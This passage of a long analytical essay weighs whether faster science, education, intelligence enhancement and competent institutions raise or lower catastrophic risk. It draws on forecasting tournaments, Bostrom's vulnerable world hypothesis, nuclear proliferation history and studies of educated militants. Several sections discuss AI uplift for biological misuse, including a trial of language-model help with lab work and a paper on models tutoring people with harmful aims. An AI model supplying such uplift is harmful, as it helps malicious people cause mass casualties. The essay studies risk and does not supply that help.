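In the full model, a return of 68 means that a dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns \$50,000 a year. Clancy calculates the return under two assumptions about health.

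| Forecast of the new danger | Extra yearly chance of death | Deaths a year at today's population | Return, steady health gains | Return, shrinking health gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 170,000 | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 3.1 million | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 10.6 million | 43 | 0 |

If gains stay steady, a lost year of science slows population growth forever, so the model counts people who are never born. If gains shrink, the number of births stays constant and lifespans approach 120, so the model counts only early deaths. Clancy prefers the second figures, which fit population forecasts better.

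The break-even point is an annual death toll slightly above the estimated 10 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021. Even the experts' forecast is less than a third of that. Timing also matters little. If the danger began immediately instead of in fifteen years, the experts' forecast would lower the return with steady health gains from 239 to 227. So if humanity survives even the worst engineered pandemics, faster science is worth its risks by a wide margin.

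### Superforecasters and experts

Clancy takes his forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 14 biosecurity experts. They made forecasts alone, argued in groups, heard the other camp's reasoning and revised their answers. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10 percent.

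The gap is much wider for extinction. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01 percent among superforecasters and 1 percent among experts. Clancy converts the tournament's answers into a yearly risk once the danger has begun, which is 1 in 625,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 for experts.

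The experts expected more biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did, but fewer that kill at least 100,000. Their extinction forecast therefore doesn't look like an extrapolation from ordinary bioterrorism.

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are about three times more likely to be right than the experts. He notes that the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to see less risk. Among superforecasters, the best fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The optimists may have scored better because they understood the arguments on both sides, but the measure may also favor people whose own opinions are close to the crowd's.

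Clancy also suspects that some participants were habitually pessimistic. The third who worried most about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third who worried least gave 0.01 percent. AI has no effect on asteroids, so one group is probably biased. He argues that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, whereas tournaments penalise forecasters who are too optimistic. This seems plausible, but short-term tournaments contain few extreme events, so they give little practice in judging them.

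The experts' track record is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts are. In a 2014 study, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and one happened. Even if 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was a 24 percent chance of one attack or none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a more recent test. Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results of a randomised trial of AI help with laboratory work, and the superforecasters were the most accurate. This supports Clancy's preference, although predicting how well people perform in a laboratory is very different from predicting extinction.

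### The extinction risk that reverses the answer

If an engineered pandemic could end humanity, the expected loss from an extra year of danger is roughly the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future that would be lost. Clancy measures that value in years of present world welfare, each equal to a year of wellbeing for 8 billion people at today's living standards. Assuming shrinking health gains, faster science stops being worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 19,000 such years under the superforecasters' risk estimate, or only 95 under the experts'.

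Multiplying 19,000 years by a risk of 1 in 625,000 gives 0.03 years, so a year of the world's science is worth about 11 days of present world welfare. The figure is low because the benefits are small for each person, come late and may never come. Dividing 0.03 by the value of the future gives the extinction risk at which faster science stops being worthwhile.

| Value of the future, in years of present world welfare | Yearly extinction risk at break-even |
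|---|---|
| 95 | 1 in 4,375 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 19,000 | 1 in 625,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 33 million |

The first row is lower than the division implies because the experts also expect more deaths from events short of extinction, which cut the value of science to about 8 days.

The extinction probability at which faster science stops being worth the risk depends on how much the future is worth. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Somebody with that view should take the experts' forecast seriously but might ignore the superforecasters'. But if there is even a tiny chance that humanity will settle the galaxy, the future is worth far more than a million years of the present, and both forecasts count against faster science.

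Discounting can bring the value of the future back down. Clancy calculates that a future much like the present is worth 19,000 years at a discount rate of 0.05 percent a year, and 95 years at 1.4 percent. US government guidance from 2023 uses 1.1 percent for the most distant effects, so an official who followed it would accept faster science if they relied on the superforecasters' forecast and reject it if they relied on the experts'.

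In November 2024 The Unjournal published reviews of Clancy's paper, including Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). The reviews covered a replication of the results, the choice of economic and biological assumptions, and further checks Clancy could run. He replied in detail that December in *Authors’ response to Unjournal evaluations* (2024).

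The discount rate is the assumption that deserves the most scrutiny. At 1.4 percent a year, a life lived a thousand years from now counts for less than a millionth of a life today. Few people would accept that as a moral principle, but the rate can also be defended as the yearly chance that humanity ends for some other reason. Using a constant rate then means assuming that this chance never falls. Someone who thinks humanity may reach lasting safety should use a rate that declines over time, which makes the future much more valuable and faster science harder to justify.

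### Clancy's reply to the extinction worry

Clancy still concludes that faster science is very probably good. He gives the experts a 1 in 4 chance of being right about the scale of the danger. If they are right, he thinks there is an even chance that scientists have already made the discoveries that make the danger possible, so slowing science would come too late. If scientists haven't made them yet, he thinks there is an even chance that faster science would also speed up defences and so lower the risk. That leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

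He does not weigh that 6 percent against the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. The calculation is simple, however. Six percent of the experts' risk is about 1 in 70,000 a year, nine times the superforecasters' figure. Counting only that risk, faster science is not worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare.

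But by Clancy's own odds, there is another 6 percent chance that the danger is just as large and faster science reduces it. If the two effects are about the same size, they cancel out. For anyone who values the far future, the decision then depends on whether faster science really is as likely to reduce the danger as to increase it, and Clancy's evidence on that point is mostly historical.

Researchers turn to new threats quickly. The US National Institutes of Health spends roughly in proportion to the deaths each disease causes. Its infectious disease institute grew quickly in response to AIDS, and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 percent of new scientific papers concerned Covid-19, which hardly anyone had heard of six months earlier.

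Attention does not guarantee a solution, though. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, fifteen years after doctors described the first cases, and there is still no vaccine. A response that begins after the first disaster also helps only if humanity survives it. Clancy answers that forecasters think a survivable engineered pandemic is much more likely than one that kills everybody, so the world would probably get a warning.

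Better science might also make the dangerous period less dangerous. In Clancy's model this period lasts about 50 years on average, so entering it a year early adds about 2 percent to the time spent in danger. To offset that, better science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally cuts ordinary death rates by only 0.26 percent.

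### Knowledge that serves both ends

Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals with separate policies, much as a government can cut taxes to help growth while subsidising renewable energy to protect the climate. This works best if it is possible to reduce the dangers without giving up much of the knowledge. Von Neumann doubted that it was, and two more recent writers have made his doubt more precise.

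In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from ordinary materials. Physicists could not have known whether they were before doing the research, and could not have undone the discovery afterwards.

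Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and some of the world's billions of people will want to cause destruction. A technology could also lead to disaster without terrorists if it gave an advantage to whichever country struck first, or let millions of people each do a little damage that added up.

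In his 2023 essay *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen calls the worst discoveries "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe. His 2025 essay *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* argues that any deep understanding of the world can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also to nuclear weapons, and people had no way to learn only the safe parts of the theory.

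Nielsen argues that even an AI system that reliably does what its users ask can find recipes for ruin, because a system good at finding truths will also find dangerous ones. On this view, making AI obedient does not remove the main danger and may increase it, because obedient systems are more useful, so companies will build more of them.

His example is weaker evidence about applied research than about basic theory. Roughly two decades passed between the creation of quantum mechanics and the first atomic bomb, and many of the intermediate steps were much more specialised. In 1940, physicists in the United States measured how well graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and kept the result secret at Leo Szilard's urging. German physicists got a misleading result from impure graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, which helped to slow their work. Keeping one measurement secret for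 a few years had a real effect without requiring anyone to give up quantum mechanics.

Von Neumann thought useful and harmful knowledge could be kept apart for only a few years. Clancy remarks that even those years could be valuable if transformative AI is near, because a defence might take no longer than that to develop. So the fact that the separation can't last forever is a weaker objection than it seems.

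Knowledge alone is also rarely enough, since an attacker needs scarce materials for a nuclear weapon and laboratory skill for a biological one. A recipe for ruin would have to work without either, and nobody knows whether one exists.

In Bostrom's urn, each draw is also independent and no ball can neutralise another, whereas real inventions often protect against earlier ones, as vaccines do against diseases. The lack of a black ball so far is weak evidence either way. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 important inventions. If one in 333 were black, the chance of drawing none would be only 5 percent, which suggests that black balls are rarer than that. But later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones, and if civilisation had drawn a black ball, nobody would be left to record it.

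Dangerous knowledge is therefore hardest to separate from the rest in basic research, which general improvements to science mostly support. A donor who makes all university research more productive can't leave out the dangerous findings, though the people who later apply those findings can still choose what to develop and publish.

### When AI does the research

In Clancy's model, AI matters mainly because it may make the past useless as a guide. But AI can also change the lags that his results depend on. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. Even if they are right about research, factory construction and medical trials may not speed up as much.

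The world is exposed to a new danger from the time a discovery can be misused until protection is ready. Suppose misuse takes four years of research and learning the skills, while protection takes three years of research and three of testing and production. The world is then exposed for two years. If AI made the research and learning five times as fast without affecting testing or production, misuse would take 0.8 years and protection 3.6, so the exposure would last 2.8 years.

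| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse becomes possible after | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Protection is ready after | 6 years | 3.6 years |
| Years of exposure | 2 | 2.8 |

Misuse arrives 3.2 years sooner but protection only 2.4 years sooner, so the period of exposure grows from two years to 2.8. Cutting testing and production from 3 years to 2.2 would bring it back to two. Discoveries would also come more often. If AI raised the rate from one dangerous discovery per decade to one every two years, and each exposure lasted 2.8 years, the world would face seven times as much exposure in an average year.

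Covid-19 vaccines show that research can account for very little of the delay. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a vaccine of this type in December. Trials, manufacturing and review took nearly all the time in between, so designing the vaccine faster would have saved almost no time. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, though fewer than one in ten had in low-income countries. The whole process took far less time than the 54 years in Clancy's model because governments spent heavily and treated the task as urgent.

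Protection could still gain more than misuse if governments prepared the slow parts in advance, or if AI helped with safeguards that need no medical trial, such as detecting new outbreaks. But AI might also speed up misuse by replacing skills that used to require years of training. Clancy cites a 2023 working paper that demonstrated a language model's potential to tutor people with harmful aims. Critics replied that the paper had not compared the model with an ordinary web search.

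The randomised trial that the superforecasters predicted made that comparison. Forecasters expected 12 percent of the participants who had only the internet to succeed at three core laboratory tasks, and 7 percent did. Their median forecast for participants with AI help was 27 percent, but only 5 percent succeeded. As of mid-2025, then, AI had not noticeably helped novices become competent laboratory workers faster. The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, and newer models are considerably more capable.

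In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities. The best generalist forecasters gave similar answers, so the two groups disagree mostly about the risk of extinction, not about whether AI raises the danger. Forecasters overestimated how much AI helped in the laboratory trial, so they may be overestimating AI's effect on epidemic risk too.

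If AI does supply the missing skills, the case for faster basic science gets stronger in one respect. Clancy considers a world where the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers and AI eventually makes it usable. That world is just as dangerous, but slowing science would not make it safer, and funding better universities would not add to the danger. Under the experts' forecast, assuming steady health gains and a danger that starts at once, the return is 305 if the pace of science can no longer affect the danger, compared with 227 if a pause could still postpone it.

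This defence doesn't extend to AI companies whose systems make discoveries in biology, because the same systems could also supply the skills to misuse those discoveries. Such companies also might not speed up the benefits as much as the danger. Clancy told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he doubts AI as capable as humans would cause explosive economic growth. If trials, construction and adoption cause most of the delay, AI could make discoveries much faster while people wait nearly as long as before for cures.

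## Whether education and higher intelligence raise or lower risk

Faster science produces dangerous knowledge, but only people who understand that knowledge well enough can use it. Schools and universities increase the number of such people, and drugs, genetic selection or brain implants might one day do the same by raising intelligence directly. Educated people also develop vaccines, run governments and vote, so the effect on risk depends on what a few of them want and how well the rest can stop them.

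### Easier to harm than to benefit

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out the worry that higher intelligence raises risk in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). They first claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. A motorist could kill several people on any ordinary day by driving into a crowd, but almost never gets the chance to save as many. Harm is easier because a human body needs many things to work at once, and an attacker has to disrupt only one.

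Persson and Savulescu add that knowledge puts greater harm within reach of more people. In the mid-twentieth century only a few states could destroy civilisation, with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect biology and other sciences to give that power to many more people, perhaps millions, and only a handful of them would need to be willing to use it. Because moral teaching has improved human motives much more slowly than science has improved knowledge, they conclude that humanity urgently needs *moral enhancement*, possibly through drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness. If safe methods are a long way off, they see that as a reason to oppose raising intelligence in the meantime.

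As an invented example, suppose that one person in a thousand can build a weapon that could end civilisation, one in a million wants to, and the two traits are unrelated. In a world of 8 billion, eight people have both. If the authorities stop each of them with 90 percent probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or 57 percent. If education doubles the share of people who can build the weapon, sixteen people have both traits and the chance rises to 81 percent. To keep it at about 57 percent, education would also have to halve the share who want to build one, or halve each attacker's chance of succeeding.

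So the argument fails if education makes people much less malicious or makes their defences much better. Critics have tried both replies.

In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton argued that humanity already faces threats it needs science to overcome, and that refusing to make scientists more capable leaves it exposed to them. She also pointed out that the moral enhancement Persson and Savulescu hope for would have to come from scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up.

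Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight, enough to outweigh the ordinary benefits of science. This is a good reply to an argument based only on better medicines. It is a weaker reply to Fenton's point about existing threats, because a pandemic that better science would have prevented may also be a major catastrophe, and its risk would then deserve the same special weight.

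In 2011, the bioethicist John Harris argued that much wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and bad reasoning. A racist, for example, usually believes false things about other groups, and education can correct them. In his view, better reasoning can therefore help people act morally as well as solve technical problems. Harris also worried that biological moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has no merit.

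In *Getting moral enhancement right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu replied that traditional moral education is probably not enough, given that people already have the means to wipe out life on Earth. They argued that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, whom nobody considers unfree. They also doubted that false beliefs are the root of racism, since hostility often comes before the beliefs. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they added that effective moral enhancement would depend on moral reasoning rather than replace it.

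Harris also objected on practical grounds that holding back cognitive enhancement delays progress that saves lives. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese argue, as Fenton had, that the delay would also hold up moral enhancement. This seems to be a real problem for the proposal to wait. But it doesn't force anyone to accept cognitive enhancement in general, because a government could fund research on the biology of altruism without first making everybody cleverer.

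*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) raises a different objection, that nobody can raise intelligence and leave morality alone. Thinking well partly consists of moral goods, which may include intellectual honesty, so a serious attempt to improve someone's thinking has to aim at those goods too. This is plausible about good judgement in general, but making a weapon takes much less. A person can be careful and honest about chemistry and still hold monstrous beliefs about who deserves to die.

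### Less time, but better used

Bostrom considers a similar question about AI in *Superintelligence*. Smarter people would probably build machine intelligence sooner, but they would also make faster progress on the control problem, which is how to keep a machine much more capable than humans from acting against them. He therefore compares a short period of preparation by smarter people with a longer one by people like us.

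He thinks the answer depends on the problem. Suppose a future weapon would give every later war a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be for countries to lose the habit of going to war, which takes decades of experience, so humanity should want the weapon to come late. He sees the control problem differently because nobody can gain experience with a superintelligent machine before one exists. Preparation therefore has to consist mostly of reasoning, and smarter people reason better and are more likely to notice that there is a problem.

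The benefits and harms of enhancement can be closely balanced. Suppose people now gain one unit of preparation a year and machine intelligence is 20 years away, which gives them 20 units. Enhancement brings machine intelligence forward to year 14 and makes reasoning 1.5 times as productive. If all preparation comes from reasoning, people end up with 21 units and are slightly better off. If half comes from experience that builds up at the same yearly rate however intelligent people are, they end up with 17.5 units and are worse off.

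When Bostrom wrote in 2014, there was little to experiment on. AI companies now test safety methods on each generation of systems before building the next, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Safety research therefore relies more on experience than he expected, which weakens his reason for preferring smarter people to more time. That reason still holds for anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that the hardest part of safety research needs a chain of deep insights.

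### Schooling and violence

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many politicians and academics called for more education in poor countries as a remedy for terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) found very little evidence that this would work.

Their main test concerned Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant organisation. Using biographies from the group's weekly newspaper, they compared 129 fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 with 120,796 Lebanese of the same ages in a 1996 survey. The biographies gave the schooling of only 78 fighters, 47 percent of whom had attended secondary school or gone further, compared with 38 percent of the population.

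Secondary schooling was associated with about 32 percent higher odds of being a Hezbollah fighter, after allowing for age and poverty. Fighters made up roughly three in 10,000 people in their age group, so the difference is about one person in 10,000. The increase in odds fell to 19 percent, and became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, after allowing for where people lived. Fighters came disproportionately from Beirut, which has better schools.

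The data have serious faults, most of which Krueger and Malečková acknowledge. The newspaper may not have described a typical set of fighters. Most died attacking soldiers or in similar operations, and only three in suicide bombings. All were men, but the survey data did not record sex. Krueger and Malečková filled in the average wherever a biography left out a fighter's schooling.

Other evidence also links education to political violence, though. Claude Berrebi collected biographies of 285 Palestinian militants and found that suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians of similar age to have finished high school and attended college. Charles Russell and Bowman Miller studied more than 350 members of 18 groups active between 1966 and 1976, including the Irish Republican Army and Italy's Red Brigades, and found that about two-thirds had some university education. Among 1,357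 Palestinians surveyed in December 2001, support for armed attacks on Israeli targets exceeded opposition by 46 percentage points among illiterate people and 68 points among those who had studied beyond secondary school.

Krueger and Malečková suggest that terrorism is a violent form of political activity, and that educated people participate more in politics of every kind. Terrorist groups also choose their recruits. A Hamas leader told an interviewer that the group had far more volunteers than it could use, and planners probably prefer recruits who can pass unnoticed in a foreign city. The pattern may therefore reflect whom the groups pick rather than the effects of schooling, but it is still evidence against the hope that schooling removes the willingness to kill.

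A country's illiteracy rate and school enrolment had no clear relation to how many international terrorist attacks its citizens carried out. However, countries with extensive civil liberties produced about a fifth as many attacks as countries with few, at the same level of income and population.

Persson and Savulescu's argument is about people with technical knowledge, and the best-known finding on such people is that engineers are heavily over-represented among Islamist extremists. The social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied a list of 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world. They found the subject of study for 178 of those who had gone to university, and 78 of these, or 44 percent, were engineers. Engineers made up about 18 percent of male students in the same countries, so the odds of being an engineer were about three and a half times as high among the 178.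 Even if nobody with missing information was an engineer, engineers made up 19 percent of the list, compared with about 3.5 percent of working men.

In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog reject the idea that some violent groups have many engineers because they want people who can build bombs. A few specialists make the bombs, and many of the engineers in Hamas held management jobs. Groups with few engineers, such as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, were just as destructive. Gambetta and Hertog instead point to blocked careers combined with a taste for order and clear answers, which may attract some people both to engineering and to these movements. Saudi Arabia, where engineers easily found good jobs, was an exception, with only 2 engineers among 20 militants whose subject was known. Gambetta and Hertog also report that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where students of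 the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

Crace (2017), in a review also titled *Engineers of Jihad*, objects that the book relies too much on one correlation and neglects religion itself. For catastrophic risk, the explanation the book rejects matters more than the one it accepts. If engineers had made their groups more lethal, this would be direct evidence that technical education makes malicious people more capable of harm. Gambetta and Hertog found no sign that engineers did so with guns and simple explosives.

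Education may affect risk differently for weapons that require expertise, but there are very few cases to judge from. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited graduates in chemistry and biology and had plenty of money. It released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. Education got the sect much further than an ordinary criminal gang, but the sect still fell far short of its leader's aims.

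### Schooling and ordinary conduct

The evidence that schooling improves conduct is better in one respect, because many countries have raised the school-leaving age. These changes affected how long people studied for reasons unrelated to their characters, so researchers can compare people who were just too old to be affected with those who were just young enough.

Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti estimated in 2004 that one more year of average schooling in an American state reduces arrests by about 11 percent, and murder and assault by almost 30 percent. A 2015 study of a Swedish school reform by Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist found that an extra year of schooling made men 6.7 percent less likely to be convicted of a crime. Krueger and Malečková cite evidence that countries where more boys attend secondary school have fewer civil wars, though the boys may be in school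 because the country is peaceful.

Schooling seems to affect tolerance and voting as well. Thomas Dee found in 2004 that Americans who stayed in education longer because of child labour laws or a nearby college were more likely to vote and more willing to let people with unpopular views speak in public. The same year, Kevin Milligan, Moretti and Philip Oreopoulos found the effect on voting in the United States but not in Britain, where registering to vote was easier.

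These effects are too small to answer Persson and Savulescu by changing motives alone. If the share of people who want to end civilisation fell by 11 percent, as arrests do, doubling the number who are able to do it would still raise the number of dangerous people in the invented example from eight to about fourteen. The 11 percent figure is also generous, because an extra year at school deters people from car theft and fights, but nobody has shown that it deters the rare person who wants mass death.

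Any protection from education has to come mainly from people other than the would-be attackers. Educated citizens may support arms control, report a suspicious colleague or staff a health ministry competently, all of which would reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding. Halving that chance would be a large improvement, but a single good programme for screening orders for dangerous DNA might achieve the same. Whether a more educated country sets up such a programme depends on its organisations as well as its people.

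### Where the most skilled people go

The effect of skilled people on risk is easiest to follow in AI, because so many of them now go into the field. In North America, the share of new AI doctoral graduates who went into industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Many also move abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 percent had taken their first degree in China but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States.

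Most of these people work on making AI more capable or more useful. In 2023 Aschenbrenner guessed that there were about 100,000 machine learning researchers and about 300 people working on *alignment*, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical safety in 2025, and another 500 in areas such as policy. His total for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, classified about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 as safety research.

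These figures are rough. Many of the 100,000 work on things like crop monitoring or medical scans, which don't bring dangerous AI closer. Some safety work also makes AI more useful, which helps companies sell it. Counts of current jobs don't show what the next thousand graduates will do. But the imbalance is too large for any reasonable correction to remove.

If broad gains in education increase the number of capability and technical safety researchers by 1 percent each, capability research gains 1,000 people and safety research gains 6. Moving 60 people from capability research to safety research would cut capability research by 0.06 percent and raise safety research by 10 percent. On these numbers, what skilled people choose to work on matters far more than how many of them there are.

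Supporters of *human intelligence amplification*, methods that would raise intelligence by perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, face this problem because many of the people they want to make smarter would presumably work on AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), by a blogger who works on such methods, gives several reasons to think amplification would still lower the risk.

One argument is a version of the *reversal test*. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest one, so raising it probably helps. The same blogger's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons for the opposite conclusion, without endorsing all of them, and one of these answers the argument. Institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a quick change in either direction might break them.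 In that case, it would be no coincidence that the present level was safer than slightly higher or lower ones.

Another argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. It takes more knowledge to operate on a patient than to stab one, and more to build a reactor that produces useful power than one that melts down. If the first dangerously powerful AI has to be safe on the first attempt, people must work out how to make it safe in advance, without trial and error. Extra intelligence should then improve safety more than it increases danger. Persson and Savulescu start from a similar premise, that harming is easier than helping, but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that anyone with enough knowledge can already cause harm, whereas tsvibt assumes that a shortage of good ideas leaves humanity in danger.

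The sequel gives reasons to doubt that higher intelligence helps safety research more than capability research. As Yudkowsky argued, capability research is easier to divide among many people, and each success suggests others. Safety research may need a few extraordinarily clever people, so modest increases in intelligence across the whole population would mostly help capabilities. Clever people may also favour exploratory work that needs only an ordinary computer, and regulators would struggle to find such work.

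tsvibt also hopes that cleverer laboratory leaders would see the danger and stop, and that other researchers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings of people plainly more able than themselves. The record so far is discouraging. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction, and all three companies went on building more capable systems. They may have judged that a rival would build them anyway, a problem that intelligence alone does not solve.

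A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes a similar point about intelligent people in general, estimating that about 11 million people would score above 145 if IQ scores everywhere followed the standard curve, and that almost none of them work on AI risk. Another reader replied that this is a large overestimate, because the curve is based on the richest and healthiest countries. The commenter then redid the estimate country by country and got 6 or 7 million. Even six million would outnumber McAleese's 1,100 safety workers by more than 5,000 to one. The blogger answers that judging such problems well takes high intelligence together with other, rarer traits, so more intelligence would help the people who have those traits. Other commenters take the same facts as a reason to raise wisdom first, though nobody knows how to measure it. The post compares raising IQ alone to giving a three-year-old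 an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

Much of this dispute may be irrelevant to AI because of timing. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post in favour of intelligence amplification, points out that a child born with enhanced intelligence today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. The post argues that having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 would still cut existential risk by something like a percentage point.

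That estimate is possible but requires strong assumptions. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody has built dangerous AI 40 years from now, and the hazard rate after that is 1 percent a year, removing ten years of hazard lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. The reduction is that large only if enhanced researchers end the danger as soon as they arrive.

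## Whether more competent institutions restrain danger or build it faster

Skilled people do most of their work inside organisations, and a well-run organisation gets more out of them. A competent government can notice a hazard early, agree on a response and enforce it. It can also run a weapons laboratory well or win a technology race. Competence here means the ability to achieve one's aims, whatever they are. Weapons programmes are a useful test of how competence affects risk, because many states have attempted the same dangerous task with very different organisations.

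### Why later nuclear projects took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), compared 17 dedicated attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Three of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010 succeeded, after about 17 years on average, and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote.

Ten of the 17 projects succeeded. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among those ten is about 0.6 percent, so the falling success rate is unlikely to be luck. The longer average time is weaker evidence because it comes from only three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18 years) and North Korea (29 years).

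Most analysts had expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build as the technology grew older and better known. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even countries with little industry would not find it difficult to make a bomb. Most of the states that started weapons programs after 1970 had also run a research reactor for years beforehand, unlike the pioneers.

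Hymans's explanation is that a project goes well when leaders give its scientists and engineers ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this in a state where officials follow rules and professional standards than in one where a ruler treats the government as personal property. He told The Diplomat (2012), a magazine on Asian affairs, that rule-bound states ran most of the early projects, while authoritarian states with weak institutions have run most of those since about 1970. He thought export controls and inspections had helped to slow projects in recent years, but less than bad management had.

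Hymans's main example of failure is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the nuclear weapons project in 1987 and, in his account, stifled it with political control. His main example of success is China, where General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from the interference common elsewhere in Mao Zedong's state. China tested a bomb in 1964. The reviewer for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concluded that a project does best with high priority, a gifted manager and political leaders who leave it alone.

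McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, agreed that bad management had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but two of them doubted that the bad management came from bad government in general. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blamed the chief scientist, who kept his teams from sharing information, along with weak industry and a shortage of skilled staff. The same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. China's leaders interfered more than Iraq's, but China still built nuclear weapons.

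Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history under the kind of regime whose projects Hymans expects to fail. The United States ran the fastest, although it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Fuhrmann found the American speed hard to explain without the Second World War. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome, and he agreed that the index was crude.

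These objections weaken the link between good government and speed more than the link between project management and speed. A ruler who badly wants a weapon can sometimes create one well-run organisation inside a badly run state, so general incompetence does not reliably protect the world. It has probably still given some protection. Libya tried for 33 years to build nuclear weapons and failed, and if all ten of the later projects had succeeded, as the early ones did, seven more states would have built them.

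Michael Chase concluded that Japan and South Korea, well-governed American allies with advanced industries, could probably build nuclear weapons quickly if they lost faith in American protection. Hymans agreed, and added that the most capable states have always been the most able to cause havoc.

Competence also affects how much a country gains from foreign knowledge. Hymans argued that foreign help greatly benefits well-managed projects but does much less for badly managed ones and may even harm them. Yugoslavia's civilian nuclear links with Western Europe gave its scientists a way to emigrate, and the country lacked the talent it needed when Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb in 1974. Fuhrmann doubted that many other countries fit this pattern, and his own research suggested that civilian assistance encourages proliferation. If Hymans is even partly right, better institutions and faster science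 each strengthen the other's effect on weapons development as well as on medicine.

### Secrecy and priority in biological programmes

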